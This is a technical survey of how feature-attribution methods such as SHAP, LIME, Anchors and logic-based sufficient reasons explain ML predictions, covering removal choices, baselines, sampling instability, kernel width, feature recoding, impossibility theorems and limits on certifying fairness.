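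The copied-feature example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the model outputs 5 for the impossible input (0, 1) and otherwise still outputs x₁. It is still right about every input that occurs. But for (1, 1), the marginal attribution of x₁ changes from 1/2 to −3/4 and that of x₂ from 0 to 5/4, so x₁ now appears to lower the output. Someone who wants to hide discrimination can exploit this by training a model to behave differently on unrealistic inputs.

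A defender of marginal removal can reply that how the program handles these inputs is part of its behaviour. Testing whether code reads x₂ means changing x₂ while holding x₁ fixed, even if that never happens in the data. In the modified model, the attribution to x₂ correctly shows that the code reads it. This is more useful to a developer looking for bugs than to an applicant, whose file will never contain such a combination.

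Chen and colleagues accept that marginal removal produces unrealistic inputs, but think both kinds of removal are meaningful when used for the right purpose. Their experiments, like those of Janzing and colleagues, used linear models, whose weights are the same for realistic and unrealistic inputs, so the experiments don't show how much harm unrealistic inputs do with a neural network or a large set of decision trees.

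### When the features are independent

With independent features, marginal and conditional removal give the same values. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest rewriting models in terms of independent underlying factors, but leave this to future work. This rewriting would settle the dispute about removal, but *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) shows that SHAP can still assign credit to features that don't matter for the case being explained.

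For example, a lender might score employees on their income and self-employed people on their savings. Suppose half the applicants are employees and all the features are independent. An employee has savings that would put her 20 points above average on the self-employed formula. Her own score doesn't depend on savings, but when her employment type is hidden, knowing her savings raises the average output by 10 points. Savings are revealed before employment type in half of the orders, so her savings get an attribution of 5 points.

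Amoukou and Brunel propose explaining groups of similar cases instead. Their method, R-LOCO, measures how much worse the prediction for each case becomes when a predictor is trained without a given feature. It groups cases in which the same features matter and gives each case its group's average importance for each feature. In the lending example, employees could form one group, in which savings have no importance.

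This fixes the problem with savings, but the importances now measure how useful a feature is for predicting cases in that group, not whether it raised or lowered this applicant's score. Two applicants in the same group get the same explanation. A user who needs feature contributions that add up to one person's score would still need something like SHAP.

### Background data and baselines

Even after choosing marginal removal, one has to decide where the replacement values come from. The earlier model of default risk starts at 2 percentage points and adds 4 for each late payment and 1 for each open loan, so it gives 17 to the applicant with three of each. Changing the background data can reverse the sign of an attribution:

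| Background data | Average late payments | Average open loans | Base value | Late payments | Open loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 1 | 3 | 9 | +8 | 0 |
| Refused applicants | 5 | 3 | 25 | −8 | 0 |

Her three late payments make her riskier than the average applicant but safer than the average refused applicant. Both explanations are correct, and both add up to 17. A reader who sees only "late payments: −8" could conclude that paying late helps.

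Sundararajan and Najmi suggest choosing the baseline to suit the person who will read the explanation. For a refused applicant, the baseline could match her age and differ from her only in things she can change, such as whether she has a high school diploma. Age then gets an attribution of zero, and the explanation covers only the things she can change. The drawback is that someone has to choose the baseline, and the reader has to understand it.

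The average of all applicants may not describe any real applicant, even though it seems a neutral choice, because a yes-or-no feature such as having a guarantor can average to 1/2. Averaging the model's outputs over real background rows avoids this problem, but Kumar and colleagues point out that the resulting base value may still be one that no real case produces. For example, the base value can be 1/2 for a model that outputs only 1 for approval or 0 for rejection.

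It also matters whether the software draws the hidden features together or separately. Kernel SHAP takes them from the same background row, so they fit each other even if they don't fit the known features. Datta's 2016 method draws each feature separately. Sundararajan and Najmi compare the two using the model x₁·x₂ when x₂ is a copy of x₁. With both features hidden, the average output is 1/2 if whole rows are drawn and 1/4 if the features are drawn separately. The output for the input (1, 1) is 1, so whole rows leave 1/2 to divide between the features and separate draws leave 3/4.

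Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, on the principle that a ranking or heatmap should come with the assumptions behind it. For SHAP, this means reporting at least the value function and the reference data. Readers could then see why two SHAP explanations of the same prediction disagree, though they still wouldn't know which value function to choose.

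### Changing a feature in the world

Janzing and colleagues' causal argument for marginal removal applies only to the program, where the inputs cause the output. It doesn't cover how the features affect each other outside the computer. If the applicant pays off a loan, her savings probably fall as well, but a marginal SHAP value for open loans doesn't account for that drop in savings.

Her actual risk may also not change as the prediction does. If late payments are a sign of money trouble, deleting them from her file would lower her predicted risk without making her more able to repay. The loan experiment by Chen and colleagues changed entries in applicants' files in this way, so it measured the effect on the model's predictions, not on whether the applicants would repay.

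Conditional removal accounts for correlations, but a correlation can come from a common cause. Losing a job could lead a person both to pay late and to take out more loans. Conditional removal would then credit the number of loans for helping to predict late payments, even if paying off a loan would not reduce them. *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* (2023) proves that contributions under conditional removal combine direct and indirect causal effects, which a single SHAP value doesn't separate.

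As with the sickness score, a SHAP value can mislead about how the model's output would change, and Kumar and colleagues show that this can happen even with a single feature. Their model is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The average output is 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so her SHAP value is +2. This output is the maximum, so any change in x would lower it, though the positive SHAP value might lead her to think that a higher x would raise it. Marginal and conditional removal are the same with a single feature, so choosing between them wouldn't change her SHAP value.

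Turning an attribution into advice requires further assumptions about how the data came about. Sarpong and Commey say that studies rarely state these assumptions and even more rarely satisfy them. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) looks for conditions under which changing a model's input reveals a real effect, and *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that measuring the importance of several features together needs causal context. A lender advising a refused applicant can start more simply, by changing one entry in her file and querying the model again. The lender would then need evidence from outside the model about whether she could make that change and what else in her file would change with it.

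## Why explanations change between runs and settings

Two people who agree on how to remove a feature can still get different explanations of the same prediction, for four main reasons. The software draws altered copies of the input at random, LIME's users may choose different kernel widths, someone may have recoded the data (by grouping ages into bands, for example), and the model may really treat two similar inputs differently. More queries reduce only the differences caused by random sampling.

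### Random sampling

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one prediction of a random forest trained on breast cancer data. Each run used 1,000 altered copies of the input and selected five features with the Lasso. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order varied. A single run would not have shown a doctor which three were stable.

Such differences shrink toward zero as the number of copies grows. Garreau and von Luxburg proved in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) that LIME's weights on tabular data converge to fixed values, and *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) has a similar result for images. The random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of copies, so halving it takes four times as many queries.

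It is harder to say how many copies are enough. *GLIME* (2023) derives a number that is guaranteed to suffice when each part of the input has an even chance of being kept. For d parts and a kernel of width σ, it grows roughly in proportion to

d⁵ · 2⁴ᵈ · exp(4/σ²).

Each additional part multiplies the number of copies required by more than 16, and reducing the kernel width from 1 to 0.5 multiplies it by about 163,000. This is a worst-case guarantee, and LIME's explanations often stabilize with far fewer copies. But it reflects a real problem, because only a few copies have much weight under a narrow kernel.

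Zhou and colleagues' repair, S-LIME, chooses the number of copies during the run. The Lasso adds features one at a time, each time taking the one most correlated with whatever the surrogate has not yet explained. Before accepting a feature, S-LIME compares it with the runner-up and estimates how often their order would reverse in a fresh run. If that would happen too often, it draws more copies and starts again. The new number of copies is

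n′ = n · (z_target / z_now)²,

where the two z values are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the reversal rate the user accepts and the present one. Suppose that after 1,000 copies the order would reverse in 20% of fresh runs, and the user accepts 5%. Then n′ = 1,000 × (1.645/0.842)², or about 3,820.

If two features matter equally, like the loan applicant's savings and guarantor, no number of copies will show which one to select. Zhou and colleagues therefore set a maximum number of copies, after which S-LIME accepts whichever feature happens to be ahead. S-LIME tests only which features enter the explanation, not whether their weights are accurate.

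BayesLIME, which Dylan Slack and colleagues published in 2021, fits the surrogate by Bayesian regression to estimate how uncertain each weight is. It gives each weight a credible interval, a range that should contain the weight with a stated probability, such as 95%. For two tied features, the user would see overlapping intervals, which are more informative than an arbitrary choice between the features.

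Adding queries narrows the intervals, but each one covers the weight for only one kernel and one way of coding the features. Two users with different kernels could both get very narrow intervals for the weight of the applicant's steady income that don't overlap, one around 0.75 and the other around 0.89. Amoukou and Brunel show that even exactly calculated LIME weights can, like SHAP values, credit features that play no part in the case being explained.

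### The fewest queries that could work

*GLIME* gives a number of queries that is guaranteed to be enough. In *The Query Channel*, Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) looked instead for a number that is too small for any method. They treat an explanation as a message sent over a noisy line. The message is the set of features the model uses, and each query supplies a limited amount of information about it.

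If a model uses two of its 12 features, there are 66 possible pairs, so identifying the right pair takes log₂ 66, or about 6 bits. If each query supplied at most one bit, no method could reliably identify the pair with fewer than about six queries. More generally, suppose that identifying the set of features a model uses takes H bits, and that each of T queries supplies at most c bits. Karakaya and Ercetin prove that if H/T stays above c, the probability of identifying the wrong set approaches 1 as the problem grows, whatever the algorithm.

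A simulation of the case with 12 features compared three ways of finding the pair. A search through all 66 pairs began to succeed at close to the predicted number of queries. The Lasso, standing in for LIME, needed more queries, and an ordinary regression on all 12 features, standing in for Kernel SHAP, needed the most. Some of the instability of LIME and Kernel SHAP is therefore due to the regression rather than to a shortage of information. However, searching every possible set isn't feasible with hundreds of features.

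Another test used a photograph of an astronaut and an artificial model whose output was the total brightness of the face plus random noise. With 300 masks, the explanation located the face well when the picture had far fewer than 150 patches, and failed as the number of patches approached 300. Karakaya and Ercetin attribute the failure to the information limit. It may owe as much to their regression, which with that many patches was estimating about as many weights as it had outputs. Either way, dividing a picture into more patches requires more queries.

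The theorem applies less directly to real classifiers because the calculations assume that the output is a weighted sum of the features present plus Gaussian noise. Most classifiers return the same output every time for the same mask, so the "noise" mainly stands for interactions between features. Interactions aren't random, and methods such as ProxySPEX can model them. For example, eight queries reveal everything about the loan model, even though its features interact. The theorem also concerns identifying the exact set of features, and many users would accept a list that is nearly right.

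### When the kernel width erases a feature

Garreau and von Luxburg began with a simplified version of LIME for tables. Their *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) assumes normally distributed data and a kernel that measures the actual distance between a copy and the input. If the black box is a linear model, the weight of feature j settles on

wⱼ = λⱼ · (m_in − m_out),

where λⱼ is the model's own coefficient. The surrogate only registers whether a copy's value falls in the same range as the input's. So m_in is the average value of the feature among copies inside that range and m_out the average among copies outside it, with closer copies counting more.

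A feature that the model ignores has λⱼ = 0 and gets no weight, but a feature that the model uses can also get no weight if m_in and m_out are equal. Garreau and von Luxburg showed this with the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, which uses two of ten features. With a kernel width of 1, LIME gave x₁ and x₂ weights of about 11.4 and −4.1, although their coefficients are equal in size. With a width of 0.53, the weight of x₂ vanished. x₁ still had a clear weight, so the kernel was not too narrow to work at all. More queries would only have brought the weight of x₂ closer to zero.

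In the released software, by contrast, the kernel depends only on the mask, so it treats every value outside the input's range the same, however far away it is. Garreau and von Luxburg's later paper shows that for a linear model the kernel width then cancels out of the formula, so it can't remove a feature from the explanation.

For models that aren't additive, the explanation still depends on the kernel width. On a model trained on wine data, even the sign of one feature's weight changed with the width. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend a wide kernel, because the weights stop changing once the kernel is wide enough. But at that width all copies count almost equally, so the explanation is stable but much less local.

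They also write that all the weights go to zero as the kernel narrows. This can't be true of a plain least-squares fit, because their formula for linear models doesn't contain the kernel width. The weights do go to zero in the software, because it uses ridge regression.

### Recoding a feature

A feature that the model uses can still vanish from an explanation because of how LIME's software divides numbers into ranges. The ranges can also give similar applicants opposite weights. Suppose incomes are spread evenly between $0 and $100,000, and a linear model adds one point to an applicant's score for every $1,000. The software uses four ranges by default, so an applicant who earns $51,000 falls between $50,000 and $75,000. The average income in her range is $62,500 and the average of the other three is about $45,800, so her income gets a weight of +16.7, while the income of an applicant who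 earns $49,000 gets −16.7.

| Income | Four ranges | Five ranges | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $49,000 | −16.7 | 0 | −1 |
| $51,000 | +16.7 | 0 | +1 |

With five ranges, both applicants fall in the middle one, whose average equals that of the others, so income disappears from both explanations. Garreau and von Luxburg found the same effect in an experiment with ten features, where changing from four ranges to five brought every weight close to zero even though the model stayed the same.

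Recoding can also happen before the data reach the model. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a random forest to predict from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000, and left it unchanged. Patel grouped people's ages into 3, 5 or 10 bands, with either equal widths or equal numbers of people, and replaced each age with the midpoint of its band. Patel then used Kernel SHAP and LIME to explain the same 120 predictions with the original and the grouped ages.

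Both explainers are random, so Patel also measured how much the attribution of age changed when nothing but the random seed was different. The table gives the median change due to grouping as a multiple of that chance variation:

| Age bands | Kernel SHAP | LIME | Predictions that changed class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 | 5.8% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% |
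| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.2 | 1.7% |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 1.0 | 3.3% |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% |

Kernel SHAP's attribution to age changed by more than chance would explain in all six cases, and LIME's in only two. With age split into three bands of equal width, the median change for Kernel SHAP was about two percentage points of predicted probability. Its attributions often changed noticeably for people whose predicted class stayed the same, so checking that a new coding leaves the predicted class unchanged isn't enough. The order of the features hardly changed, though, and the three most important were usually the same.

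LIME's low figures don't show that it is more reliable. Its attribution of age varied nearly seven times as much between runs as Kernel SHAP's (in each method's own units), which makes any other change look small by comparison. Patel compared original and grouped ages using the same random draws, so a figure below 1 means only that grouping mattered less than rerunning the software. SHAP values also have to add up to the output, so a change in the output must show up in some feature, whereas LIME's constant term can absorb it.

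Part of the change in Kernel SHAP's result was also correct, because the model was given a different input. With three bands of equal width, the model receives everyone under 41 as a 29-year-old. Patel proves that Kernel SHAP then gives exactly the result it would give for the original model if the ages of the person and the background data were all rounded this way. The experiment can't separate the effect of rounding the ages from the effect of the coding.

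The experiment covers one feature, one data set and one forest, and Patel turned off LIME's own division into ranges, which most users leave on. The changes may be much larger or smaller elsewhere. Still, rerunning an explainer on unchanged data before interpreting a difference takes little effort and would be useful with any model.

### Similar inputs with different explanations

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argued that similar inputs should have similar explanations. They measured this by searching the neighbourhood of an input x for the worst case. If e(x) is the explanation, their measure is

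L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖,

where x′ ranges over inputs within a distance of 0.1. A value of 5 means that some small step changes the explanation by five times the length of the step.

LIME and SHAP explanations were stable on a linear classifier but varied considerably between neighbouring points on a small neural network. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added noise to images of handwritten digits that barely altered the network's probabilities, but the explanations changed. LIME's changed dramatically, probably because it highlights a few whole patches. Methods that use gradients were more stable overall, but the gradient maps for two nearly identical photographs of a dog looked very different, even though the probabilities for the same breed were 0.7308 and 0.7307.

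These results drew attention to the problem, but the measure combines several causes of instability. If two LIME runs on the same input differ by 0.05 through sampling alone, two inputs 0.01 apart can score 5 even if the model treats them identically. Searching for the worst case makes this more likely because it selects runs with large sampling differences. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola reported no repeated runs on unchanged inputs, the check that Patel used eight years later. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that LIME's ranges could account for some of the instability, since similar inputs on either side of a boundary can get very different weights, like the applicants who earn $49,000 and $51,000.

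Sometimes the explanations for two similar inputs should differ. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree that first splits on whether a feature is above 3. Inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 go down different branches, where the tree may use entirely different features. The same explanation for both would be wrong about at least one.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that someone debugging a model may want to see such jumps, but they think that someone using a model to learn about the world needs explanations at least as stable as the model, and perhaps more so. This seems right, but an explanation that leaves out the jumps no longer fully describes the model. Stable explanations can also be uninformative. As Patel points out, an explainer that always returned the same numbers would be perfectly stable.

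Changing either the model or the explainer can make explanations more stable. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) shows that models whose output changes smoothly tend to have more stable explanations. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) studies C-LIME, a version of LIME that adds normally distributed noise to the input. It proves that L, the most an explanation can change per unit of change in the input, is at most G/(2σ), where G is the model's steepest slope and σ is the spread of the noise. This limit holds for any number of features. Doubling the spread halves the limit, but the explanation then averages over a larger region and may miss what the model does close to the input.

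### A model with known importances

These stability tests don't show whether an explanation is correct. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, checked explainers against a model that people can read directly. They used an American health survey of 442,067 people to train an explainable boosting machine to recognise who had had a heart attack. Such a model adds up a separate contribution from each feature and from some pairs of features, so one can calculate each feature's overall importance exactly.

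They ran Kernel SHAP and LIME on this model and compared the resulting feature rankings with the exact one using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Kernel SHAP scored 0.724 with 25 samples and 0.870 with 500, while LIME stayed near 0.626 regardless of the number of samples. These scores mean that Kernel SHAP with 500 samples ordered about 94% of feature pairs correctly, and LIME about 81%. About six of LIME's top ten features were in the true top ten.

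The samples are probably people whose predictions were explained, not queries per explanation, because TreeSHAP appears on the same scale and doesn't sample masks. If so, Kernel SHAP improved mainly because an average over 500 people varies less than an average over 25, and the result gives little evidence about whether more queries make a single explanation more accurate.

The comparison also favours SHAP because a feature's global importance is usually calculated as the average distance between its contribution and its mean contribution. For a purely additive model, this equals the average size of the feature's SHAP values. LIME's weights instead converge to the difference between the contribution of a person's own range or category and the average contribution of the other ranges or categories.

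For example, suppose that a past stroke adds 1 to the model's score and being male adds 0.4, and that 4% of people have had a stroke and half are men. A yes-or-no feature that applies to a share q of people and adds a to the score has a global importance of 2q(1 − q)a, but LIME gives it a weight of a or −a for everyone:

| Feature | Share of people | Global importance | Average size of LIME weight |
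|---|---|---|---|
| Past stroke | 4% | 0.08 | 1.0 |
| Male | 50% | 0.20 | 0.4 |

The two rankings are opposite, but neither is wrong. Being male matters more across the whole population because it applies to so many people, while a stroke makes more difference to someone who has had one. The survey has many yes-or-no questions about fairly rare illnesses, so this difference could explain much of LIME's low score, and taking more samples would not change it.

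Global importances are therefore a fair test of whether local explanations can be combined into a ranking for the whole model. On this evidence, LIME is a poor choice for that purpose, at least for this model and survey. Global importances are a weak test of the local explanations themselves, because errors about individual people can cancel out in an average. A better test would compare each person's explanation with the contributions that the model added up for that person, which an explainable boosting machine also provides. This would first require deciding whether to measure a contribution relative to the average, as SHAP does, or relative to the other categories, as LIME does.

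## What an explanation can prove about a model

Suppose three models each take a single number that is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. For these inputs, the first model outputs 0, 2 and 4, the second outputs 4, 2 and 0, and the third always outputs 2. All three output 2 for the input 1 and have an average output of 2, so the SHAP value for that input is 2 − 2 = 0 in each case. This value alone therefore doesn't show whether a model's output rises, falls or stays the same as its input increases.

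Any method whose attributions add up to the output minus the average must give the feature an attribution of 0 in all three models, even though their slopes at 1 are +2, −2 and 0. More queries can't fix this, and neither can switching between marginal and conditional removal, because the two are the same when there is only one feature.

### Attributions that add up

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem extends to realistic models with many features. Their theorems apply to methods that satisfy both local accuracy, which they call completeness, and linearity. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the same attribution as it would if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradient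 along a straight line from a baseline to the input. LIME lacks local accuracy, so the theorems don't cover it.

The theorems also assume that the feature can vary around its present value and that some of the background data lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The model must also come from a class rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition, but linear models don't, and their attributions do reveal how they behave.

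Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the input and any number, some model has that behaviour and gets that number as its attribution. One can build such a model by changing its outputs far from the input. In the example with inputs 0, 1 and 2, suppose the output is 2 at input 1 and falls steeply there. If the outputs at 0 and 2 add up to −11, the average of all three outputs is −3 and the attribution is 2 − (−3) = +5. A user who took +5 to mean that a higher input would raise the output would be wrong.

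Suppose a user tries to tell rising models from falling ones by their attributions alone. If her rule recognises each rising model at least 90% of the time, it will recognise some falling models at most 10% of the time. She could do as well by ignoring the attributions and answering "rising" at random nine times in ten. SHAP has both of the properties in the theorem, and the theorem limits what a user can infer from it. Sarpong and Commey make a different claim when they summarise the result as showing that no method can have a small set of reasonable properties.

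People do make such inferences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers studying cancer trials who took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival.

The theorem is about the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable for the models people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied the average case, using models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. They explained the input x = 1. Under a condition on the background data, the attribution and the slope had opposite signs for between a quarter and a half of the models.

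They then trained ten neural networks on each of five tables and three sets of images. The user had to say whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more and, in a separate task, whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did much better than chance on the images, where each feature was a single pixel.

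The version of LIME in this experiment drew its copies from near the input. The released software doesn't do this by default for tabular data, so its users may not get the same advantage.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model to find out. For example, to test whether the output reacts to a feature anywhere within a distance δ of its current value, the user tries n random values in that range and concludes that it reacts if any output differs from the original.

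This test never gives a false alarm. It can miss a reaction that occurs only in a narrow part of the range, but a limit on the model's steepness also limits how narrow that part can be. If the output changes by at most L per unit of the feature, the test detects a reaction of size ε with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the fraction 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.4, and five queries give a probability of 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%.

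The number of queries needed rises quickly when features can act together. To find out whether a model reacts to a watermark covering ten pixels, the user has to vary all ten at once. A random query lands in the right region with a probability of about 0.4¹⁰, or one in 10,000. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting a reaction more than 90% of the time would take roughly 20,000 queries. That is feasible for a small classifier but takes a lot of computation for a large one. The user also has to know an upper limit on how steeply the model's output can change.

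### Rankings and equally good models

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when two of the features are strongly correlated. Training can then produce two equally accurate models that each rely mainly on a different one of the two. A ranking that is faithful to both models has to change from one to the other, so it isn't stable. Leaving the two features tied would avoid the conflict but make the ranking incomplete. For example, a lender who retrains a model every month could see the main reason for refusals switch between two correlated features without any change in accuracy. The proof is four lines long, and a computer has checked it in the proof language Lean.

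Correlated features are also a problem within a single model. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that one number per feature can't represent some very simple functions of a correlated group, and proposes attributions for groups of features instead.

### Reasons that hold for every input

Explanations based on formal logic can prove that the values of certain features guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. The proof covers only inputs that share those values. Such a set of features is called a sufficient reason, and researchers usually also require that no feature can be dropped from it without losing the guarantee. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, call this minimal set an abductive explanation.

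One can find a minimal reason by starting with all the features and trying to drop them one at a time. For the loan applicant, dropping steady income leaves savings and a guarantor, and the model rejects someone who has only those, so steady income has to stay. Savings can go, because the model approves everyone with steady income and a guarantor. The guarantor then has to stay, because steady income isn't enough on its own. The result is steady income and a guarantor. Trying to drop the guarantor before savings would give steady income and savings instead.

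These are also the applicant's two anchors when all eight masks are equally likely. Steady income alone became an anchor when most of the altered copies had savings and most had a guarantor. But it is never a sufficient reason, because an applicant with steady income and nothing else is a counterexample, however rare such applicants are.

A program needs a complete description of the model to rule out counterexamples to a rule. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, translated boosted trees into logical constraints. They used a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of constraints or proves that none exist. If the solver proves that no input meets the rule but gets a different prediction, the rule holds for every input. The method uses the model's internals, so it isn't model-agnostic.

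The first example is a model that sorts animals into classes. It labels a pit viper a reptile, and Anchors explained this label with the rule that an animal with no hair, milk, teeth or fins is a reptile. A toad in the same data set meets all four conditions, but the model labels it an amphibian. The solver produced a rule with no exceptions: an animal with a backbone and a tail but no feathers, milk, fins or legs is a reptile.

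This rule omits venom, even though the model's score for "reptile" depends only on whether the animal is venomous. The six conditions keep the score of every other class so low that "reptile" wins with or without venom. The rule can therefore explain why "reptile" wins without explaining how the model calculates the reptile score, which would require mentioning venom.

### Checking Anchors and LIME

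Ignatiev and colleagues then checked explanations for every distinct row of five data sets. For LIME, they treated the selected features as a rule and gave each explanation the same length as a known minimal reason. The table shows how many explanations had at least one exception among all possible inputs, and how many were both valid and minimal. The rest were valid but longer than necessary.

| Data | Anchors, has an exception | Anchors, valid and minimal | LIME, has an exception | LIME, valid and minimal |
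|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 80.5% | 17.9% | 61.3% | 30.8% |
| Lending Club loans | 3.0% | 97.0% | 24.0% | 75.6% |
| Prison records | 99.4% | 0.2% | 94.1% | 1.3% |
| COMPAS (risk of reoffending) | 84.4% | 13.9% | 71.9% | 7.5% |
| German credit | 99.7% | 0.1% | 85.3% | 0.1% |

The test counts a single exception among all possible inputs as a failure, even if it combines values that no real person has. Anchors allows exceptions in up to 5% of its own altered copies, so these figures don't show that it fell short of that standard. LIME comes with no claim that its features suffice for the prediction. Still, the results show that a reader who treats either kind of explanation as a guarantee will usually be wrong, and the exceptions can be real cases, as the toad was.

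A rule without exceptions is longer and takes more time to find. On the German credit data, which has 21 features, the average anchor had 2.2 conditions and the average minimal reason had 9.0. On average, computing an anchor took 0.39 seconds and repairing one took another 8.26 seconds. The loan data were easier because one or two conditions were usually enough to determine the prediction. Finding minimal reasons is NP-hard, and Ignatiev and colleagues expected their method to suit small and medium-sized models.

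For larger models, one can check only a sample of inputs for exceptions. This makes the method model-agnostic again, but the guarantee covers only the sample. Finding no exceptions in a random sample supports a claim about most inputs, as an anchor does, but not about all of them.

### An irrelevant feature with all the credit

Logicians call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason. Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva have argued since 2023 that SHAP is flawed because it can give credit to irrelevant features and none to relevant ones. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, give an example with two yes-or-no features:

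| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1, 1), the output is 1. It stays at 1 as long as x₁ = 1, whatever x₂ is, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant. If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 3/4. It is 1 when one knows only that x₁ = 1, and 5/4 when one knows only that x₂ = 1. The Shapley values are therefore

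x₁: ½(1 − 3/4) + ½(1 − 5/4) = 0,

x₂: ½(5/4 − 3/4) + ½(1 − 1) = 1/4.

The irrelevant feature, x₂, gets all the credit because it makes a large difference for inputs with x₁ = 0. The choice between marginal and conditional removal can't be the cause, since the features are independent and the two methods therefore agree. The lending example with separate formulas for employees and self-employed people had the same problem.

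To see how common this is, Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one of the function's 16 inputs, but this happened in at most about one in ten of all the predictions. An irrelevant feature outranked every other feature in 1.9% of the functions and in at most one prediction in 600. Trained models are not a random draw from all possible functions, so the rates in practice could be higher or lower.

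One reply is that relevance concerns which features can guarantee the output, while SHAP divides the difference between the output and the average. For someone who knows nothing about the input, learning that x₂ = 1 raises the expected output from 3/4 to 5/4. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers that advocates of Shapley values had promised more. Štrumbelj and Kononenko wrote in 2010 that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. That is true if "influence" means changing the value function, but many readers would take it to mean changing this prediction.

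The reply is right about the mathematics. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines a score as misleading if it disagrees with relevance, so part of its case against SHAP is true by definition. But the practical worry remains, because someone who wants to change the output and sees scores of 0 for x₁ and 1/4 for x₂ would probably change x₂, which does nothing. Changing x₁ would raise the output to 3/2.

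Relevance can also mislead, because a feature is either relevant or not, with no degrees in between. A feature that matters only for one very unusual combination of the other features can count as relevant, just like one that matters for half of all applicants.

### Changing the value function

In *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva blame the value function, not Shapley's formula. In 2025, Marques-Silva and colleagues proposed keeping the formula and setting v(S) to 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, this gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0.

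For the loan applicant, a set is sufficient exactly when it contains steady income and either savings or a guarantor. The new value function gives the same table as treating hidden features as absent, so the Shapley values are again 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The proposal also works when the classes are names that can't be averaged, such as animal species. But it no longer shows whether a feature raised or lowered a score, and a set that preserves the prediction for 99.9% of inputs still gets a value of 0.

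A measure that gives zero to the irrelevant features and only to them is also hard to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifier. Computing such a measure would also decide which features are relevant, so it cannot be done quickly in general unless every NP problem has a fast solution.

The researchers' program, nuSHAP, avoids this by checking sufficiency on a sample, which can reintroduce the original fault. Suppose the sample for the two-feature model lacks the input (0, 1). No sampled input with x₂ = 1 then has a different output, so x₂ appears sufficient on its own, and each feature gets 1/2. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that a poor sample can produce explanations that don't match the model, though they also describe nuSHAP as guaranteed not to mislead.

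They compared the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven data sets, using a score that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no overlap. The average was 0.84 on the iris data, which has four features, 0.37 on the income data and 0 on handwritten digits. They concluded that SHAP's rankings were misleading in almost all the tests. But they used nuSHAP as the standard, so the comparison shows only that the two measures differ, often by a lot. In 2026, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva went further and called for reassessing the most significant conclusions researchers have drawn with SHAP.

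### Certifying that a model is fair

A developer can build a model whose LIME and SHAP explanations are misleading, so these explanations alone can't prove that the model is fair. An audit can also fail when nobody intends to deceive. If x₁ in the two-feature example were an applicant's gender, its SHAP value of 0 would suggest that gender played no part, even though changing the gender would change the output.

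Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that the limit applies to every model-agnostic post-hoc method, because whether a model reasons fairly depends on causal assumptions that the data can't confirm. They also describe a problem that checking outcomes would miss. Two applicants who differ only in a protected characteristic, such as race, both get a loan, but the model penalises one of them more for debt. Explanations could alert an auditor to such a difference, which she could then test by querying the model.

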